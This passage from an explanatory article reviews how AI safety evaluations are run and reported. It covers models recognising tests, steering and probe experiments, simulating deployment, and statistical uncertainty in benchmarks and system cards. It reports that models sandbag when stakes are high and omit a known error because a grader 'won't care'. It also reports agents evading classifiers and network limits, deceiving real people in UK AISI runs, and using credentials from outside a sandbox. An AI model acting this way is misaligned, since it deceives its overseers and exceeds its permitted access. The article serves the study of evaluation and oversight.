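Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" for a model's broader habit of reasoning about grading or oversight that the scenario doesn't mention. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% at the end of that stretch to 2.7% in the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight. In another test, where a high score would have unwelcome consequences for the model, metagaming and deliberate underperformance both increased.

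System cards from 2026 show no steady trend in how often models mention being tested. Anthropic reported in June that Sonnet 5 did so significantly more than earlier models, and in July that Opus 5 did so less than the models it was compared with, for unclear reasons. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that two measures of this behaviour moved in opposite directions for Opus 4.8. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that its model mentioned testing about as often in safety tests as in response to prompts from real use, except in tests of attempts to bypass safeguards. The report adds that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

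Researchers can examine a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one prompt from real use, the best probe for each model scored the test prompt higher more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This shows that the activity contains information about whether a prompt is a test, though the model may not use it. A probe can also pick up differences in format that have little to do with testing.

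Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions, and found a case where unspoken reasoning about a grader may have affected the result. An earlier version of Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would mention the overlap. At the same point, the tool produced the phrase "the grader likely won't care", although the prompt had not mentioned a grader. The model's final report gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap. Anthropic picked this example from transcripts its monitors had already flagged, so it can't be used to estimate how common such cases are.

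### Experiments that change awareness directly

Researchers can check whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by using steering, which strengthens or weakens the pattern of internal activity associated with that awareness, and running the same test again. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tried this on Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, an open model. Weakening the pattern hardly changed the model's rate of self-preserving answers. Strengthening it cut the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%, while the share of responses containing words about testing rose from 0.8% to 5.2%.

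Both results make sense if the model seldom recognised this test but behaves better when it does. In the formula, this means r was small and t was lower than u, so the original score was about right. A more recognisable test of the same model could then give a score that is much too low. However, steering could also make a model answer more cautiously just by disturbing its internal activity.

Anthropic found that using steering to weaken Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested modestly increased some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects on other tests. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes the system card's two explanations. The first is that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggested. The second is that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model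 detects suspicious requests, in which case it would do the same with real users and the ordinary score would be about right. The blog post suggests that this should not be hard to check. For instance, Anthropic could apply the same steering to conversations with real users who asked for harmful help. If the unsteered model refused those requests as reliably as it had in tests, that would favour the second explanation.

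### Tests built from real conversations

If models recognise tests by their artificial requests, an evaluator can use real requests instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with ChatGPT. The researchers took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A language model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers scored its real conversations in the same way and compared the rates.

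The method made the test much harder to recognise. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of runs from each group of ordinary tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, partly because users sometimes try out a model's abilities or ask for help with schoolwork. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

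Williams and colleagues also provide unusually direct evidence of predictive validity, or how well a test score predicts what happens later. Over three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, forecast and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation comes from the large differences between categories. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and produced extremist content in about five, so any method that ranks the categories correctly will do well. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts correlate with the observed rates at 0.88, only slightly better than the previous model's rates do, at 0.87.

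Forecasting changes is a harder test. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which had caused failures in the past, on nine kinds of disallowed content. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the difficult prompts seven times. Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts were on extremism, where they had produced no unsafe responses from either model and so predicted no change.

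But on the main statistical measure, the simulation did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model. The simulation was closer than that assumption for eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. Evaluators don't know in advance which rates will change that much, so they can't use the simulation only where it works best.

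The largest error was in forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. Most of the error remained, so that part came from differences between the simulated and real software rather than from changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

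The same model scored the forecasts and the real conversations, so any failure it always overlooks would be missing from both. The simulation also covers only one reply per conversation and, like any limited test, can easily miss very rare failures.

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's records, but they can use public data such as WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues' forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often, which is better than guessing but would be a weak basis for choosing a model.

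### Realistic tasks for agents

Agents are harder to test this way because they read files, run programs and contact other services. Letting an untested agent repeat a real task could cause the harm that the evaluator wants to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. A detector shown a real and a simulated ending mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. After they gave the imitating model the original record, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to some services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about chance. The detector was based on GPT-5.4, and a stronger model might still find differences.

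Anthropic's audit of Opus 5 included 163 scenarios that began with real sessions from inside the company, chosen for their good opportunities to undermine its safety work. UK AISI also used new methods to make its scenarios more realistic, and it says these methods are the main reason the model rarely said it was being tested. But Opus 5 could still tell the tests from real use when asked, so UK AISI says it can't be confident that the model's good results represent its behaviour in deployment. Sabotage tests are hard to make realistic partly because they need an opportunity for sabotage, and most real work doesn't offer such a clear one.

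### Monitoring after release

Once a model is in use, its developer can observe its behaviour without simulating anything. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Opus 5, it found occasional attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response, and an agent may produce hundreds during one task. If each task took 200 completions and incidents were independent, a rate of 0.01% would affect about 2% of tasks.

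Monitoring counts only the behaviour it detects. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also warn that a model which behaves well only because it expects oversight may misbehave where it expects none, for example when handling data that a company is unlikely to log. Records from monitored use could then be biased in the same way as test results. They found little sign of such reasoning, which they call metagaming, in ordinary use. It was confirmed in about 0.03% of ChatGPT replies in one sample.

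*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that the data companies collect on clicks, retention and completed tasks don't validate claims about alignment. Users may even reward a fault, as they did with the flattering GPT-4o update. Monitoring also finds a problem only after the model has had a chance to do harm.

### UK AISI's runs in July 2026

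In July 2026, UK AISI accidentally observed AI agents in conditions between a test and real use. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. The agents also had access to the live internet, so they could affect people outside the test. In ten of the runs, UK AISI found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations, including attempts to deceive people. It found no evidence that these actions caused real harm.

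Ten of 122 runs is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of 4.5% to 14.4% if the runs were independent. The breakdown by model is more informative.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The 8.2% combines results from different models, so it is not the rate for any particular one, and a different mix could have produced a figure close to 0% or above 20%. The intervals are also too narrow because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity. There were therefore fewer than ten independent cases.

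The runs show that this behaviour is possible, and probably not extremely rare, for Mythos 5 under these conditions. If it occurred independently in one run in 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in 43 runs would be only about 4%. This calculation needs some caution, since UK AISI runs many evaluations and published these results because of the incident.

UK AISI's figures can't be used to estimate how often a customer's agent would go beyond its task. The challenges were difficult, and UK AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to think it could succeed only by going beyond the task, though some agents did so even with correct instructions. Anthropic reports that incidents in its own use of Mythos 5 were about as rare as with Opus 5, but this can't be compared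 directly with UK AISI's figures because Anthropic counted completions in ordinary work and UK AISI counted whole runs on hard tasks.

UK AISI also describes the evidence as mixed on whether the agents realised that they were acting on real people. If they thought everything was part of the exercise, this would be an example of a model behaving worse because it thinks it is in a test. That would not be very reassuring, since an agent at work in a company could make the same mistake.

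### What varied tests can reveal

A battery can include tests that vary in how easily a model can recognise them as tests. Suppose an evaluator gives a model the same 2,000 requests twice, once in an exam format and once inside realistic conversations. The model fails on 1% of the requests in the exam format and 3% in the conversations. The difference is more than four standard errors, so she knows that the 1% depends on the format. She would not have learned this from exam-style runs alone, even with a hundred thousand of them.

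If she also knows how often the model recognises each version, she can estimate the rate in real use. Suppose it recognises 75% of the exam versions and 25% of the realistic ones. The formula for the measured rate then gives two equations:

0.25 u + 0.75 t = 1%

0.75 u + 0.25 t = 3%

The solution is u = 4% and t = 0%, so the model should fail on 4% of requests it takes to be real. This is the true rate in use in the opening example, although neither test measured it directly.

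The calculation assumes that recognition is the only relevant difference between the versions and that the model reacts to it the same way in both. It also needs a measure of recognition, and the model may not mention every test it recognises. If it mentions half of them in each version, the estimate of u is still 4%, because both measured shares are halved. But if it never mentions the realistic tests it recognises, she will take the 3% as the rate in real use, which is too low. Real data would also be noisier, and she would want more than two versions to check whether the failure rate falls steadily as recognition rises.

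If both versions give 1%, signs of testing may not affect the model's behaviour, or the model may have detected that both were tests. More runs can't distinguish these possibilities. She could have another model try to distinguish the realistic version from real conversations, or use steering if she has access to the model's internals. She could also use a person-fit check to look for odd patterns of responses, though a model that is equally cautious on every item would often pass it. After release, she can compare her forecast with the rate found by monitoring and use any large difference to judge how far to trust the same tests on the next model.

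## How safety evaluations are run and reported in practice

Most researchers who publish a new language model benchmark report its scores without estimating the uncertainty. Developers and outside testers repeat their tests more often, but it can still be hard to tell from their reports how much to trust a result.

### Two reviews of benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024 for new language model benchmarks. It found 445, and 29 experts answered the same list of questions about each one. Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The usual error bar assumes a random sample, but only 17.1% of the papers chose any of their items at random from a defined set.

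The experts' judgements were only moderately reliable. Pairs of experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers, with an average kappa of 0.52, which would mean agreeing about 76% of the time on a yes-or-no question. The 16% is therefore approximate, but the true share could be half only if the experts had missed more than two thirds of the statistical analyses. The review covers benchmarks of every kind, and only 8.1% of them concern alignment.

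In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) looked only at safety, which they defined broadly enough to include bias and privacy. They read benchmark papers in batches until no new kinds of practice appeared, which happened after 160 benchmarks, and then continued to 210 to make sure. One author classified each benchmark and another checked the result.

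| Practice | Share of 210 safety benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Acknowledges uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer | 94% |
| Uses fixed, predefined test data | 89% |
| Has a pass/fail rate as its main or only score | 79% |
| Tests single exchanges, not conversations | 68% |
| Distinguishes degrees of harm | 17% |

This way of sampling is good for finding out which practices exist, but the percentages may not hold for all safety benchmarks. The 94% is consistent with Bean and colleagues' 16%, because acknowledging that a judge can make mistakes is much easier than measuring how much those mistakes matter. Yu and colleagues found that most practical effort goes into checking the judges, for example by having several vote. Few benchmark makers rerun their tests or vary the prompts.

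AIR-Bench 2024 has been criticized for reporting an 89% refusal rate without an interval, but adding the usual one would not be enough. With the benchmark's 5,694 requests, that interval would extend only about 0.8 points either side, so leaving it out hides very little. It would also exclude the uncertainty from the choice of judge and wording, which could easily be several times as large. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that separated out the variance due to wording, temperature or interactions.

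### Repeated runs in the GPT-5 system card

System cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, describe a good deal of repeated testing. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes OpenAI's own tests as well as results from outside organisations such as SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and Apollo Research, which tests for deception.

| Test | Problems | Runs of each | Main result |
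|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | Over 100 | 16 | Chance of at least one success in 12 attempts |
| Attacks on simulated networks | 5 | 30 | Chance of at least one success in 12 attempts |
| Software repairs | 477 | 4 | Average success rate |
| SecureBio's biology questions | 5 sets | 10 | Mean and standard deviation over runs |
| Apollo Research's deception tests | Over 180 environments | About 25 on average | Share of runs with deceptive actions |

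Even 30 runs can leave a result very uncertain. An earlier OpenAI system, ChatGPT agent, failed one of the network scenarios in all 16 attempts. When OpenAI tested it again with 30 attempts, it succeeded once. By the usual formula, one success in 30 gives a 40% chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, so a single successful run can raise the score from 0% to 40%. The 95% interval for the success rate per attempt runs from about 0.1% to 17%, so the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts could be anywhere from 1% to 90%.

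Apollo Research found deceptive actions in roughly 4% of more than 4,600 runs of GPT-5, compared with 8% for OpenAI's earlier model o3. If runs in the same environment correlate at 0.5, those 4,600 runs provide only about as much information as 350 independent ones. The average also depends on the mix of scenarios. In a test that pressed GPT-5 to falsify a log, it did so 3.4% of the time when the goal was weakly worded and 20.7% of the time when the prompt described the goal as the model's only measure of success.

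Yu and colleagues recommend treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use. That may suit a test made of simple requests, but Apollo Research designed its scenarios to provoke deception, so its rates could be higher than those in ordinary use. In conversations representative of ordinary use, OpenAI's monitor flagged 2.1% of GPT-5's responses and 4.8% of o3's. These rates aren't directly comparable with Apollo Research's because the two counted different things, but both found about half as much deception in GPT-5 as in o3.

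OpenAI uses language models to judge responses in its tests for disallowed content. To test jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, it inserts known ones into its requests. This varies the wording, but only in ways that an attacker might choose. On requests about non-violent crime, GPT-5's thinking model gave safe responses 99.5% of the time and o3 98.5%. OpenAI describes the two models as generally on par, though o3's failure rate is three times as high. That would mean one failure against three in 200 prompts, which could easily be chance, or 10 against 30 in 2,000, which probably isn't. OpenAI gives neither the number of prompts nor a confidence interval beside these results, so readers can't tell how likely the difference is to be chance.

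### Why resampling attempts can make intervals too narrow

OpenAI calculates 95% intervals for average success rates with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. For each problem, a computer draws at random from the recorded attempts, allowing repeats, until it has as many as were recorded. It then recalculates the overall success rate. It repeats this process thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the resulting rates form the interval.

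OpenAI warns that confidence intervals computed by resampling a model's attempts can underestimate the uncertainty when there are few problems, because the problems stay fixed. Suppose a model attempts ten problems 16 times each, always solves five of them and never solves the other five. Every resample gives exactly 50%, so the interval has zero width. But if the ten problems represent a larger population of similar ones, the result is much like five successes in ten trials, which gives an interval of roughly 24% to 76%.

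The zero-width interval is correct if the evaluator cares only about those ten problems and the model really does solve five of them every time. In NIST's terms, it is an estimate for fixed questions, and it is a mistake to apply it to hacking or biology in general. Resampling the problems as well as the attempts would give an interval for performance in the broader field.

OpenAI adds that the method works worst when the success rate on a problem is near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts. The interval can then be too narrow even for a fixed set of problems. For example, a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem will fail four attempts in a row about 81% of the time. Resampling those four failures can only produce more failures, so the interval doesn't reflect the 5% chance of success.

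SecureBio's results have a similar limit. On its human pathogen test, GPT-5's thinking model scored 53.7% with a standard deviation of 3.2 points over ten runs, and o3 scored 58.3% with a standard deviation of 2.1. The average of ten runs is about three times as precise as a single run, so o3 was almost certainly better on those questions. The standard deviations don't show whether o3 would do better on new questions.

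METR, a nonprofit that assesses catastrophic risks from AI, reported a much wider interval. It estimated that GPT-5 completes half of software tasks that take a person 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. That interval includes the estimate for o3, 1 hour 30 minutes. A rough measurement can still be enough when the result is far from the limit. METR concluded that the dangers it was assessing were unlikely, partly because GPT-5's abilities seemed far from sufficient for them.

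### Newer system cards

Developers often state in words whether a difference is larger than chance would explain. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI warns that evaluations "are subject to some variation" and reports statistically significant improvements on requests about self-harm and non-violent illicit activity. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic describes the model's election integrity results as slightly lower than Opus 5's but within the margin of error.

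Such statements are better than treating every difference as real, but their meaning depends on whether the margin of error covers the choice of requests and judge as well as random variation in the model's responses. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI attributes several drops in safety scores to natural noise because they were not statistically significant. To judge that explanation, a reader would need to know how large a drop the tests could have detected.

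According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep an AI away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 21%. The rate was 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model.

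If the scenarios are independent, the 3.1% has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could then easily be due to chance, while Sonnet 5.5 is probably worse than both. The fall from 21% to 3.1% between two versions of Mythos is far too large to be due to chance. It is less clear that the new version would behave as well outside a test, because it expressed suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

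Tests with people are much smaller. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes the same model's system card on a trial in which experts worked on difficult scientific tasks with the model's help. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The 95% interval for that share is about 57% to 93%. The result reflects participants' opinions, since nobody did the task both with and without the model.

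thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached the next threshold for biological risk, but objects that nobody outside can tell what result would have crossed it. More participants would narrow the interval without fixing this, because there is no stated limit to compare it with. OpenAI is somewhat clearer about which tests count. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the evaluations used to assess each level of biological capability separately from "additional informational assessments".

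### One fixed judge for AILuminate

MLCommons gave up some variety in its safety benchmark, AILuminate, to make the scores repeatable. Version 1.0 used several judges together. Since version 1.2, according to Messing, the benchmark has used one deterministic evaluator that MLCommons trained, which gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same response.

A fixed judge makes scores easier to compare. If two developers test their models six months apart, the later one doesn't benefit from a judge that has become more lenient. But in Messing's analysis of the benchmark, differences between judges contributed the most to the error in the average score, and randomness within a judge contributed almost nothing. Using a single deterministic judge removes only that randomness and turns the differences between judges into a constant bias.

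The change is therefore more useful for ranking models than for checking one against a limit. Even rankings can be distorted if the judge is strict only about certain kinds of response, and developers can learn which responses a fixed judge scores well. MLCommons could limit both problems by keeping the fixed judge for published scores and having people and other judges check a sample of its verdicts.

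### Joint tests and official requirements

Institutes that test the same model together can discover that settings they had overlooked affect the score. In 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes got conflicting mathematics scores because their answer-extraction methods and reply limits differed. Each institute kept these settings the same for all its runs, so its own error bar would not have included their effect.

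Yu and colleagues recommend recording the exact details of a test, including the access date, the address of the service, the model's numerical precision, the system prompt and the version of the judge. These records would let another team repeat the test or find out why its result differs. Measuring how much the score would change under other reasonable settings would still take at least a few runs with those settings.

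The EU's code of practice calls for providers of the most capable general-purpose models to run evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Rerunning a fixed test mainly helps with reproducibility. To get evidence of external validity, which means that the results hold outside the test, providers have to vary the requests and settings or compare the results with the model's behaviour in use.

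### The case for simpler tests

Agent tests are expensive to repeat. In MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning skills that OpenAI ran on GPT-5, an agent gets 24 hours for each competition. One pass through the 30 competitions in OpenAI's subset can take up to 720 hours of agent time, and ten passes can take up to 7,200. OpenAI had already cut the set from 75 competitions, choosing from those with smaller datasets and shorter running times. This saves money, but the result then applies to smaller tasks, and repeating the test would not correct for that.

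Developers also have little time between models. Anthropic published the Opus 5.5 card on 22 September 2026 and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* on 9 November, 48 days later. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 took three weeks. A simple test can prevent the release of a bad model if it finishes in time, but even a thorough test can't if it finishes after release. To save work, OpenAI didn't repeat its main safety tests on the version of GPT-5 that uses extra computing power for each answer. It considered the ordinary thinking model a strong proxy.

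Frequent changes to a test also make its scores harder to compare. When OpenAI expanded its network test from two scenarios to five and gave the easier ones 30 attempts instead of 16, it had to rerun the older models. Recent models score almost perfectly on OpenAI's standard test for disallowed content, so it phased in a harder one more gradually, publishing both sets of results for a time so readers could connect the old scores to the new ones.

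These are good reasons for developers to run fewer tests, but not to leave out the details of the tests they do run. A developer already knows how many requests it used, how often it ran each one and how many failures its judge found. Publishing those counts would take almost no effort and would let readers work out whether a difference between 99.5% and 98.5% is two responses or twenty.
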